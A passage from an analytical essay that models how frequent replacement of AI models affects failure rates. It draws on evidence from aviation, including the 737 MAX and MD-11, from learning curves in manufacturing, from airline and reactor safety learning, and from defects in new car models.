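After many replacements the starting excess settles at a value that reproduces itself. Setting the expression equal to *E* and solving gives

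*E* = (1−*c*)·9 / (1 − *c*·e^(−*U*/*N*))

With 80% carry-over and replacement every six months, the starting excess *E* is 1.8 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.607) = 3.50, and the average rate is 1 + 3.50 × 0.787 = 3.75. *E* is higher than 1.8, which is 20% of 9, because each type retires with much of its own excess left, and lessons that nobody has learned yet can't carry over to the next type.

AI developers may learn much faster than aircraft makers. If learning is ten times faster, *N* falls to 0.1 years, or about five weeks, and the averages fall with it.

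| Accidents per million uses, on average | *N* = 1 year | *N* = 0.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kept ten years, no carry-over | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Kept ten years, 80% carry-over | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Replaced every six months, no carry-over | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Replaced every six months, 80% carry-over | 3.75 | 1.4 |

The effect of replacement depends on the service life relative to the time constant of learning. A service life of six months is half a time constant if the time constant is a year, and about five time constants if it is five weeks. Frequent replacement therefore does little harm if learning is fast and much of it carries over to the next model, but a lot of harm if either condition fails. The evidence on carry-over, for both aircraft and AI models, will matter more than the exact shape of the curve.

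However, the benefit of fast learning depends on the shape of the curve. Under Duane's power law, a product's average failure rate over its whole life is *k* times its total use raised to the power −*α*. Replacing it 20 times as often therefore multiplies the average by 20^*α*, which is 3.3 when *α* is 0.4. Ten times as much use would lower the average by the same proportion under either replacement schedule, so the ratio would stay at 3.3. In the exponential model with no carry-over, the same increase in use lowers the ratio from 4.3 to 2.6. If AI failures come from a long tail of ever rarer faults, heavy use will make every model safer but won't reduce the proportion by which frequent replacement raises the average failure rate.

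### How much better each generation must be

So far we have assumed that every generation's failure rate falls with use to the same minimum. But newer jets have had fewer accidents than older ones, and developers expect their new AI models to be better too.

If each new generation's floor is lower than the last by a fixed percentage and the early excess stays the same size, lower floors can reduce the average rate by at most 1 accident per million uses, because the floor starts at 1. Replacing a type every six months instead of every ten years adds more than that in three of the four comparisons in the table. The increase is 6.2 with a one-year time constant and no carry-over, 2.6 with the same time constant and carry-over, and 1.7 with fast learning and no carry-over. In those three cases, lower floors could not offset the increase even if the second generation's floor were zero.

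With fast learning and 80% carry-over, the cost is only 0.34, and a falling floor can pay for it. If the floor falls by a fraction *d* each time, its average over the twenty generations of a decade is

(1 − (1−*d*)^20) / (20*d*)

This has to come down to 0.66, which happens when *d* is just under 5%. The twentieth generation's floor would then be 0.40.

But a better design might well have fewer hidden faults on its first day too. If the floor and the early excess shrink by the same percentage, every case has a break-even point, because there is no longer a limit on how far the whole curve can fall. The improvement needed per generation is then as follows.

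| Needed to break even over ten years | *N* = 1 year | *N* = 0.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 21% | 12% |
| 80% carry-over | 15% | 3% |

An improvement of 21% every six months is about 38% a year, which is demanding but possible for a young technology. From the seventh month until about four and a half years in, someone who replaced the product every six months under those conditions would have a higher accident rate than someone who kept the first version. The person replacing it would make up the difference only in the second half of the decade. The improvement also has to be in the accident rate, since a model that scores 21% better on a mathematics test may be no less likely to delete a customer's files.

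### Experience by use and by calendar time

The assumption that AI developers learn ten times faster is based on how heavily people use their models. A fault that occurs once in a million uses takes about three million uses to find, by the same arithmetic that limits what a clean accident record can prove. A new airliner type that makes 100,000 flights a year would need 30 years to reach that many.

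The world's airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, including turboprop flights, according to IATA figures in Airways' *IATA 2025 Safety Report*. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), 1.2 billion people use its products each week. If each of them made one request a week, OpenAI would handle three million requests in about 25 minutes and match a year's airline flights in less than six hours. That volume is far greater than aviation's even though it is spread over several models, but most requests carry far less risk than a flight.

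This advantage shrinks when failures go unnoticed. If users recognise and report only one in a thousand of the failures a fault causes, finding the fault takes three billion requests rather than three million. At the volume assumed for OpenAI, that is two and a half weeks instead of 25 minutes, which is still quick. If no user can recognise the fault, it will stay in place however many requests are made.

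High total use also doesn't help much in detecting harm that builds up in a single aircraft or person. A thousand Comets making one flight each would not have revealed the metal fatigue. Similarly, a billion people having one chatbot conversation each provide very little evidence about how a year of daily conversations affects someone.

Some harms also take months to appear. If a model gives bad advice about a pension or a medical treatment, the consequences may become clear only after the developer has replaced the model, no matter how many other people have used it in the meantime.

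Investigations and fixes take calendar time as well. The Applied R&M Manual warns planners not to confuse hours of operation with the length of a test programme, because equipment under test spends much of its early life waiting for diagnosis, repair and modification. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes IATA's concern that late accident investigations are holding back safety improvements. Even a finished fix may have to wait. According to Albright, manufacturers tend to release software changes in groups, so pilots often hear that a correction will come in a later batch.

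AI developers can fix a fault much faster when it is in the software around the model, as when OpenAI fixed its image bug in three days. A fault in the weights may require new training, followed by tests for side effects.

Adding a delay to the model shows who bears the cost. Suppose that learning is ten times faster, nothing carries over, and no fix or lesson takes effect until *L* years after release. The average rate becomes

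average = 1 + 9·(*L* + *N*·(1 − e^(−(*U*−*L*)/*N*))) / *U*

If fixes are delayed by two months, the average rate for the type kept for ten years rises from 1.1 to 1.2 accidents per million. The average for the type replaced every six months rises from 2.8 to 5.7, because it spends a third of its life at its starting rate. If the delay is longer than six months, that type is replaced before any fix arrives, and its users face 10 accidents per million throughout. Lessons from those accidents can then protect only the users of later models, and only if they still apply to those models.

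## What one aircraft type inherits from the last

In the 1950s the US Air Force brought a new jet fighter into service every year or two, often from a company that had built an earlier one. Convair's F-106, for example, began as a version of its F-102. This is about as close as aviation has come to the pace at which AI developers replace models, and researchers could use it to study whether experience with one design made the next one safer to fly.

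### Carry-over in jet fighters

*Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* (Kamins, 1968) covered every jet fighter that the Air Force had used substantially by 1963. It compared how landing speed, the number of engines, age in service and similarity to a previous model might affect losses. It found that a second engine may do no more for safety than extensive technical experience carried over from the same company's previous model, and that landing speed mattered less than either.

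When the only engine on a fighter fails, the pilot usually has to eject, so carry-over matters a lot if it improves safety as much as a second engine does. But that comparison is uncertain, because there were only about a dozen such fighters and they differed in many ways at once. The Air Force was also more likely to buy again from companies whose earlier fighters had done well, so some of the apparent carry-over could be the skill of those companies.

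Kamins also qualified the pattern of an early accident hump, writing that reliability improved with years of service only as long as the Air Force maintained the aircraft thoroughly and kept improving them. Equipment failures had also become more important in fighter accidents over the previous 20 years, which would make the manufacturer's technical experience more valuable.

In *Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition*, Mooz (1966), another RAND researcher, predicted a future aircraft's losses without considering its manufacturer. The method uses the date of the aircraft's first flight and the record of aircraft with similar missions and, for fighters, the same number of engines. On this view, a new fighter benefits from what the whole industry has learned by the time it first flies. The two views are compatible, but they have different implications for a company's first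 fighter, which would benefit from the industry's progress but not from any earlier model by the same company.

Ten years later, Mooz (1976) checked the earlier work against 12 more years of data in *A Second Look at Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition*. Loss rates still fell continually over an aircraft's flying life, and the Air Force had adopted the estimating methods in its official publications. This second check is better evidence than a curve fitted once to old data, but the aircraft it covers, unlike most airliners, stayed with one operator throughout their lives.

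Comparing later fighters at equal flight hours gives mixed support to Kamins. The worldwide fleet of single-engine F-35s passed 100,000 hours in 2017 without a crash, although an engine fire had badly damaged one during take-off in 2014. The twin-engine F-22 lost three aircraft in roughly its first 100,000 hours, one of them on a test flight. Lockheed Martin led both programmes, and Pratt & Whitney developed the F-35's engine from the F-22's, so the F-35 had a lot to inherit. The F-16 also took its engine from an earlier fighter, the F-15, but an aircraft can inherit a part's faults too, and that engine was still new and prone to stalls. Several F-16s crashed before that fleet had flown 100,000 hours.

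These counts are too small to separate carry-over from 35 years of progress in simulators and engines. The official mishap rates would draw on larger counts, but their definitions have changed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Class A mishap, the most serious category, was one that in 2009 killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or caused at least $1 million of damage. By 2015 the damage threshold was $2 million. Even that is a small share of the price of an F-35, so damage that would have cost too little to count on an older fighter can count as a Class A mishap on a new one.

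Counts of destroyed aircraft are easier to compare, but they are small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aviation Mishaps Increase After Record Safe Year* reports that the Air Force had 24 Class A aviation mishaps in 2014 and 35 in 2015, and that the number of aircraft destroyed rose from two to seven. Of the 35 mishaps, 16 involved remotely piloted aircraft. The 19 flight mishaps were very close to the ten-year average of 18.5.

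### How a lesson reaches the next design

Some lessons reach every manufacturer through certification rules. After the Comet crashes, the British inquiry published its findings, and in 1956 US regulators began to accept fail-safe structures, which are designed to survive the failure of any single part. In 1978, the year after a 707 with a supposedly fail-safe tail crashed at Lusaka, they required manufacturers to work out how cracks would grow and when airlines should look for them. A company building its first airliner has to follow these rules even if none of its engineers remembers the accidents.

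Rules can also require new equipment on old aircraft. Allianz credits an improved ground-warning system with making crashes into terrain 50 times less likely in Western Europe and North America than in 1991.

Airworthiness directives, which work on a smaller scale, are legally binding orders to inspect, modify or stop flying particular aircraft. When an older and a newer type share a design, a problem found in either one can lead to a directive for the other. In November 2025 a 34-year-old UPS MD-11 lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, killing 14 people by Boeing's count. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MD-11. Within days it also grounded the MD-11's predecessor, the DC-10, because the two types have similar engine mountings.

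Public investigation reports let companies learn from their rivals' accidents, provided a competent investigation takes place. In international audits that Allianz cites, countries had implemented an average of 51% of the standards' requirements for accident investigation, compared with 72% for airworthiness. Engineers who move between programmes also carry knowledge that no report contains, such as why an earlier team rejected a design.

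Pilots bring habits from one aircraft type to the next. They normally need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large jet, but regulators allow closely related aircraft to share one. A pilot can then fly an A320 in the morning and an A320neo in the afternoon. Most of the pilot's experience is immediately useful on the newer aircraft, as long as both respond in the same way when something goes wrong.

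Together, these channels seem to work well for ordinary parts. Allianz reports that only one of 75 fatal jet accidents between 2003 and 2012 was attributable to the failure of an aircraft system or component other than the engines.

### Derivatives and their predecessors

A derivative should benefit from all these channels and also keep much of the earlier aircraft. Regulators generally require a significantly changed aircraft to meet current rules, but make exceptions for parts the change does not affect and for cases where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety.

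Boeing's figures to the end of 2025 show that most derivatives have had fewer hull losses per million departures than the aircraft they were based on.

| Earlier aircraft | Rate | Derivative | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100/-200 | 1.76 | 737-300/-400/-500 | 0.88 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 0.88 | 737NG | 0.16 |
| DC-9 | 1.45 | MD-80/-90 | 0.78 |
| A300 | 2.69 | A310 | 2.52 |
| A300 | 2.69 | A300-600 | 0.91 |
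| Fokker F-28 | 4.62 | Fokker 100/70 | 1.19 |
| A320 family, before the neo | 0.17 | A320neo family | 0.04 |
| DC-10 | 2.98 | MD-11 | 3.41 |
| 737NG | 0.16 | 737 MAX | 0.27 |

Seven of the nine derivatives had lower accident rates than their predecessors. But all nine also flew later, when flying in general was safer, so the table does not separate the effect of what they inherited from that general improvement.

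Boeing's table includes four wholly new types that entered service in the 1980s: the 757 (0.28), the 767 (0.55), the A320 (0.17) and the BAe 146 (1.49). The first three have lower rates than every derivative introduced in that decade. Starting from an old design therefore gave no obvious advantage over a whole service life, although it may still have helped in the first few years, which lifetime rates can't show. Engineers at Boeing and Airbus could apply what they had learned from earlier aircraft without keeping the old airframe.

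The 737-300 and its sister models also show how much these comparisons depend on their date. At the end of 2013 their rate was 0.54 hull losses per million departures, less than a third of the older 737s' 1.75. It has since risen to 0.88. As a rough estimate, the published figures imply that 29 of their 68 hull losses came in the last five million of 77 million departures. Only two of those 29 losses killed anyone on board, so owners' readiness to write off old aircraft probably explains much of the rise.

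Hull losses with deaths on board give a steadier comparison. The rate for the 737-300 group was 0.26 per million departures in 2013 and 0.27 in 2025, while the rate for the older 737s was 0.89 and then 0.87. The derivative's rate was therefore about a third of the older aircraft's in both years.

The MD-11 is the usual example of a derivative that did worse than its predecessor. It was a longer DC-10 with new engines, a two-person cockpit and a tailplane made about 30% smaller to save fuel. A computer helped keep it stable in pitch. It also landed fast, and at least four were destroyed after hard or bounced landings, at Newark in 1997, Hong Kong in 1999, Tokyo in 2009 and Riyadh in 2010. A DC-10 pilot would have found much of the aircraft familiar, but it handled differently close to the runway, where there was little time to correct a mistake.

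Yet the accident counts do not establish that the MD-11 was more dangerous than the DC-10. The MD-11's 11 hull losses and published rate imply about 3.2 million departures. At the DC-10's rate, we would expect 9.6 losses in that many flights, and the chance of 11 or more would be over one in three. The stronger criticism is that the MD-11 did not improve on the DC-10. The 747-400, another long-range derivative that entered service at about the same time, has a rate of 1.17 hull losses per million departures. At that rate, the MD-11 would have had about four losses.

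The Louisville crash shows how hard it is to tell whether a fault was inherited. A DC-10 had also lost its left engine on take-off at Chicago in 1979, in a crash that killed 273 people. Investigators traced that accident to damage from an improper maintenance procedure, while the early findings from Louisville pointed to fatigue cracks in the engine mounting. The two aircraft shared a layout, but fixing the maintenance procedure after 1979 could not have prevented cracks with a different cause.

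### What the 737 MAX was supposed to inherit

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the 737NG to the 737 MAX with little extra training. It had agreed in a contract to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to an approval first granted in 1967, and pilots qualified on the NG could prepare for it with a short computer course.

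The MAX's engines were larger than the NG's and sat further forward and higher on the wing. At steep nose-up angles they tended to push the nose up further, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down. At first, MCAS was meant to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals of both a steep angle to the airflow and strong acceleration, and it could move the tailplane by no more than 0.6 degrees.

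Test flights then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, so Boeing removed the acceleration requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS repeatedly in ordinary flight, as it did in both crashes.

The FAA specialists who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about this expansion. They agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most MAX pilots had never heard of the system before the Lion Air crash in October 2018. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

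Boeing's safety assessment relied on experience with earlier 737s. It assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway tailplane, an emergency they already knew, and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a similar failure in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulations had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the accidents, pilots had to identify the problem while the control column shook and their instruments disagreed.

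The old procedure worked the day before the Lion Air crash, when another crew had the same failure on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the tailplane and flew on to Jakarta. After the crash, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots of this procedure. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched off the motor in March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

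Official inquiries agreed on much of this but differed in emphasis. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, reliance on one sensor, and maintenance mistakes. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had examined changes to the MAX too separately and had not properly assessed their combined effect. A committee of the US House of Representatives put more weight on commercial pressure and on how much certification work the FAA had delegated to Boeing. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS for the second crash. The US safety board agreed that MCAS played a role but argued that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

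The inquiries also examined why the response to the first crash had not prevented the second. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet. It let airlines keep flying the MAX, relying on the directive while Boeing worked on the software, but the second crash came before the new software was ready. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training.

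### Which similarities protect

The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had previously flown on a 737NG. A repair shop had miscalibrated it before Lion Air fitted it to the MAX. On an NG, a bad reading would mainly have caused false warnings, but on the MAX it could trigger an automatic dive. The sensor's years of service had little bearing on what would happen when the same part failed in the new aircraft.

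A part's record therefore carries over when the part does the same job under similar conditions and its failure has similar consequences. Much the same is true of pilots' habits, which need to work in an emergency as well as on a normal flight. The MD-11 and the MAX both seemed familiar in routine use but behaved differently from earlier versions in the few seconds when pilots most needed their habits to work.

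Lessons carry over more reliably once they have become general rules. A requirement to test for metal fatigue protects even an aircraft that looks nothing like a Comet, because any pressurised metal cabin can crack. But a rule protects people only from dangers already recognised, and exceptions for new versions of existing aircraft can weaken it.

A shared name, certificate or type rating is poor evidence of safety in itself. It records a judgement that two aircraft are alike, which may depend on what the manufacturer told the regulator. Because of that judgement, engineers test unchanged parts less, regulators review them less, and pilots train for them less. This is sensible if the aircraft really are alike, but otherwise the derivative may enter service with a new danger and fewer checks than a wholly new aircraft would have had.

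## How organisations learn, forget and pass experience between products

Airliner crashes are too rare to show precisely how much experience with one type makes another safer. But factories record the cost of everything they make, and economists have used those records to estimate how fast organisations learn and forget, and how much of their experience with one product helps with the next. Fewer studies examine accidents and breakdowns.

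### A learning curve with forgetting and transfer

The standard learning curve is

unit cost = *A*·*K*^(−*b*)

where *K* is accumulated experience, counted in units of output, *A* is the cost of a unit when *K* is 1, and *b* determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *K* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright found that production costs fell by about 20% with each doubling, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. If failures per use take the place of unit cost, the curve has the same shape as Duane's.

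In the simplest version, *K* is total output to date. It can never fall, and an aircraft built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month. A more realistic version updates *K* every month:

*K* now = *d*·*K* before + own new output + *t*·others' output

Here *d* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next, so *d* = 1 means you forget nothing. The "others" may be other factories or other products in the same factory. The parameter *t* is how much you learn from one of their units compared with one of your own, and it is 0 when nothing transfers.

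Suppose a factory has built two aircraft a month for many years, with *d* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.63, values from the airliner study described below. Its experience has settled at 2 / (1 − 0.96) = 50, the level at which each month's output replaces what people forget. If production then stops for a year, *K* falls to 50 × 0.96^12 = 30.6, and the next aircraft costs (50/30.6)^0.63 = 1.36 times as much as the last one. After production resumes at two a month, the factory needs 17 months to recover half of the lost experience.

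Now suppose the factory spends the year building two aircraft a month of a similar model, with *t* = 0.7. Its experience with the original model falls only to 44.2, and the next aircraft of that model costs 8% more instead of 36% more. So work on a related product can preserve much of what people learned on the first.

### Liberty ships and the Lockheed L-1011

During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of nearly identical design. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) used the yards' production records to estimate how quickly experience faded and how much of it passed between yards. In a typical estimate, a yard lost 25% of its experience each month, which would leave only 3% after a year without production. Yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so they had apparently learned from the earlier ones. Once a yard was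 operating, however, it seemed to gain nothing more from the others' output.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary sources in the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting than earlier estimated, possibly none at all. With the new data, Thompson could account for changes in the mix of ships each yard was building. Otherwise, a yard that switches to ships that need more labour can look as if it has forgotten how to work efficiently.

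Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's records of the labour hours spent on almost every L-1011, a wide-body airliner built from 1970 to 1984. Demand was erratic, and annual output ranged from 4 aircraft to 42. Hours per aircraft fell at first, as a learning curve predicts. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose again, and they were still rising in 1980.

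A learning curve based on total output cannot produce such a rise. Benkard tested several other explanations, including a strike in 1977, changes in the rate of production and the prices of materials, but none fitted well. Adding forgetting to the model cut its squared errors by more than three-quarters. The best estimate of *d* was 0.96 a month, so 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end.

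This is a lot of forgetting for a company that never stopped production, but Lockheed had laid off workers when orders fell and could not always get them back. Its union contract also let senior workers move into better jobs when they opened up and take junior colleagues' jobs during layoffs. As many as ten people could change jobs after a single vacancy, and each had to learn the new one.

The L-1011 also provides a rare measurement of transfer between variants. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold, in the same plants as the standard model. Benkard estimated *t* at 0.70, which implies that the first -500 took about 25% more labour than a standard L-1011 would have taken at that point (0.70^(−0.63) = 1.25). Building the two in equal numbers would have kept labour hours per aircraft for both about 11% higher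 than if Lockheed had built only one, because each model would get full experience from only half of the output.

The transfer estimate is less certain than the forgetting estimate. Lockheed introduced the -500 when labour hours were already rising, which makes the effects of forgetting and incomplete transfer hard to separate. In one check that allowed for a general loss of efficiency from making two models at once, the estimate of *t* was 0.73 with a standard error of 0.17, which does not rule out complete transfer.

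A *t* of 0.70 would undo little of the improvement on a learning curve, because most of it comes early. By the 112th aircraft, hours had fallen to a sixth of their starting level. A 25% rise from there would undo a twentieth of the improvement, so carry-over, as defined in the replacement model earlier, would be about 95%. But Benkard regards 0.70 as an upper limit for transfer between entirely different aircraft. If *t* were 0.2, the next product would start at 2.8 times the hours of the 112th aircraft, and carry-over would be about 65%.

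One advantage of frequent replacement is that developers have less time to forget what they learned. Aircraft makers often wait ten years or more between wholly new types. At a loss of 4% a month, a company that built nothing in between would retain less than 1% of its experience from the last type after ten years. At the same rate, OpenAI would lose only about 9% in the 67 days that typically separate its flagships. Nobody has measured how fast AI developers forget, but after such a short gap, most of the people who built the last model are probably still there to build the next.

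### Cost learning and safety learning

These estimates concern labour hours, and an organisation can learn to make something more cheaply without making it safer, as happened with the Liberty ships. Their hulls were welded rather than riveted, so a crack could run from one steel plate to the next, and a few ships broke in two. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) studied Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker rose substantially, partly because of added machinery, but the ships became more likely to develop fractures serious enough to threaten their crews. In the published version of the paper, Thompson likewise concludes that part of the yards' measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality.

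Sailors' experience of the yard's ships was getting worse even as its labour hours suggested that it was learning quickly. A customer who judges an AI model only by its price and speed could similarly miss a decline in quality.

Manufacturers also get much better feedback on cost than on safety. They know how many hours each aircraft took to build soon after finishing it, so managers can see when they have saved hours, but they can't see when they have prevented a crash. After several years without a crash, it is hard to tell whether precautions are working or the company has been lucky, and the precautions still cost money.

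Organisations may forget what they have learned when they go a long time without serious errors. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) lists the resulting complacency among the causes of forgetting, along with staff turnover, reorganisation and new leaders. Journalists and government agencies counteract forgetting, especially after a disaster. If this is right, safety knowledge grows after failures and may shrink during long runs of success, whereas *K* in the cost model builds up steadily with output.

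Orbital launches allow a direct test of how organisations learn, because almost every launch clearly succeeds or fails and failures are common enough to count. Madsen and Desai (2010) found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot those lessons more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and on their prior experience. The number of launches, flights or requests is therefore an incomplete measure of safety experience, and makers learn less per use from a product that rarely fails.

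### What airlines learned from their own accidents

The most detailed study of safety learning, Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002), collected the 1,346 accidents and incidents that 310 US airlines had between 1983 and 1997. An incident is an event that affected or could have affected safety without causing serious harm. Including incidents gives airlines and researchers far more to learn from than crashes alone. Even so, the 12 largest airlines averaged only about three accidents and incidents a year each.

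An airline's rate of accidents and incidents tended to be lower when it had had more of them in the previous three years, after allowing for its size, age and profits. Haunschild and Sullivan treat this as a basic learning effect, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Large airlines have more events because they fly more, but they have much lower rates. The 12 largest had 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, compared with 8.78 for medium regional airlines, the smallest class. If the adjustment for size is imperfect, some of that difference would look like learning.

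The more original finding is about variety. The researchers sorted the causes of every event into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and scored the mix with

variety = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores zero, and one with four equally common causes scores ln 4, or 1.39. Airlines with more varied causes in their recent past went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. A difference of one standard deviation in variety across events went with 1.66 fewer per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.07.

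An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how this might work. Within a year, a pilot at the airline had an accident after taking off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew released another aircraft without replacing the engines' drive covers, so both engines lost oil in flight. By looking at the two events together, the airline found that its emphasis on punctual departures had made everyone hurry. It could have just blamed the individuals if it had looked at either event alone. Airlines with varied causes also had fewer pilot errors later, which fits this explanation, though the pilots themselves may have learned more from the variety.

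Previous events with a given cause did not reduce later events with that cause, except among events with a single cause. This fits poorly with the fault-by-fault model of reliability growth. That model may suit a cracked part better than haste or poor communication, which can contribute to many different accidents and which no single repair removes.

Airlines also differed in whose experience they learned from. Haunschild and Sullivan classed an airline as a specialist if it flew one or a few kinds of aircraft, as Southwest did with its 737s, and as a generalist if its fleet was mixed. Mainly specialists benefited from accidents with varied causes. Generalists' accident rates fell instead as the whole industry flew more miles, which may reflect lessons from other airlines, better technology or closer attention from regulators. The largest airlines, nearly all with mixed fleets, could afford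 departments to study the industry's accidents.

The study also found signs of forgetting. The model fitted best when it counted events from one year earlier in full, those from two years earlier at two-thirds and those from three years earlier at one-third, and ignored anything older. The airlines may have forgotten the older lessons, or changes in their fleets and routes may have made those lessons less relevant. Either would weaken the protection that old experience gives passengers.

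All of this evidence is observational, and variety is hard to separate from quantity because an airline with more events has more chances to have varied ones; the two measures had a correlation of 0.82. The researchers included both in the same models, which helps separate them, but the number of causes recorded could also depend on how thoroughly investigators examined each airline's accidents.

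Lessons do not pass automatically between airlines that fly the same aircraft either. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflectors near Concorde's wheels. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made these changes. They might not have prevented the crash, which began when a strip of metal on the runway burst a tyre, but the two airlines had drawn different conclusions from experience with the same aircraft type.

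### Reactors of the same and different designs

In nuclear power, the United States kept changing designs, while France mostly repeated them. American electricity companies bought reactors of several designs from competing manufacturers, and many sites had only one reactor. France's single national utility built long series of similar reactors and usually put several on a site.

Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, found that experience had improved operating performance in both France and the United States, but that US performance had suffered considerably from the country's mixture of designs and shortage of sites with several reactors. In terms of the formula above, a French reactor had more units around it to learn from, and *t* was higher because the units were alike. Neighbouring reactors can also share staff, who can learn about problems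 at the other reactors without waiting for a written report.

This study measures how well reactors operated, which is closer to reliability than to safety. A reactor that keeps shutting down for repairs performs badly but may not endanger anyone. The countries also differed in regulation and ownership, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than comparing reactors within one country.

A company can fail to pass on a warning even when its products have similar designs. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it did not. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island, another Babcock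 & Wilcox plant, made much the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

Standardisation also lets one fault affect a whole fleet. In 2022 the French utility EDF had about a dozen reactors out of service at once because of known or suspected corrosion cracks in similar pipes. A country with many different designs would probably have had fewer reactors with that problem, though it would also have had less experience repairing them.

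### Where organisations keep their experience

Whether experience survives a change of product depends partly on where an organisation keeps it.

| Store | How organisations lose it | What a new product can still use |
|---|---|---|
| People | Layoffs, resignations, moves to other jobs | General skills and a sense of what tends to go wrong |
| Routines | Reorganisation, lack of practice | Habits such as cross-checking work and reviewing incidents |
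| Written procedures and records | Nobody reads them or remembers the reasons for them | Rules about general dangers, but few part-by-part instructions |
| Tools and tests | Replacement, disrepair | General equipment, but little that was made for one part |

Benkard draws a similar distinction between tools and skills that carry over to other products and those specific to one product. A factory can use a hand-held welding tool on almost anything, but a die that shapes one part is useless if the new aircraft doesn't have that part. A welder's general skill transfers to a new aircraft, but detailed knowledge of how to weld one assembly may not.

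The L-1011 case suggests that people can matter more than tools or documents. Lockheed used the same plants throughout and made few technological changes after production began, yet the labour hours per aircraft rose by a lot. The drawings and machines were still there, so most of the lost experience must have been in the workers or their shared routines. Organisations retain routines largely by using them, which is a problem for safety procedures that people need only in rare emergencies.

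Adding a shift to an existing factory is a cleaner test of where a plant's knowledge is held, because new workers use the same machines. In *Organizational Learning Curves*, Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991) used transfer between shifts to examine whether that knowledge is held in the plant's technology. If all of it were, each shift would benefit as much from the other's experience as from its own. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer, whose test suites and incident records remain when engineers leave.

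A lesson that is written down or built into a tool can survive staff turnover, but the reasons behind it can be lost. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully with it for years. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 had. A number grew too large for the space the software allowed, and the main and backup navigation units, which ran the same program, both shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. Engineers had not protected the software against this overflow because the number could not grow so large on Ariane 4, and nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path.

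## Defects and recalls in the first year of a new car

Carmakers decide how much of an old design to reuse far more often than rocket or aircraft makers do. They typically redesign a popular model every five to eight years, and they sell so many cars that researchers don't have to wait for rare disasters. If a redesign brings back early faults, owners should start reporting them within months.

Many people already advise buyers to wait until a new model has been on sale for a while. Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at the US non-profit Consumer Reports, says new and redesigned cars are "almost always the most problematic" in their initial model year (Tech Brew, 2025). A model year is the production year a carmaker assigns to a car, and it usually begins in the summer of the previous calendar year.

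### What owners report

The clearest figures come from J.D. Power, a market research company that asks US owners about problems in the first 90 days. Its *Fewer Physical Vehicle Controls and More Problematic Touchscreen Make Infotainment System* (2025) covers 92,694 people who bought or leased 2025 models. Newly launched models had 203 problems per 100 cars, 7% more than the 190 for models continuing from the year before. Only two of the 18 launches had fewer problems than the average for their segment. If each launch had an even chance of doing so, the probability of two or fewer succeeding would be about 1 in 1,500.

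All the cars in the survey are equally young, so it compares new designs with old designs rather than new cars with old cars. The newly launched models may still have differed from the others in other ways. Plug-in hybrids averaged 237 problems per 100 cars and petrol cars 184, so a higher share of plug-ins among the new models would make them look worse even if newness itself caused no problems.

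The gap was probably also larger than usual. Frank Hanley of J.D. Power said that good and bad launches typically balance out, and the 2025 launches had the worst figure since the company revised the study in 2020. The difference was small and changed direction in a separate J.D. Power survey of how much owners like their cars. Continuing models scored 852 and launches 846 in 2025, but CBT News reports that launches were two points ahead in 2026.

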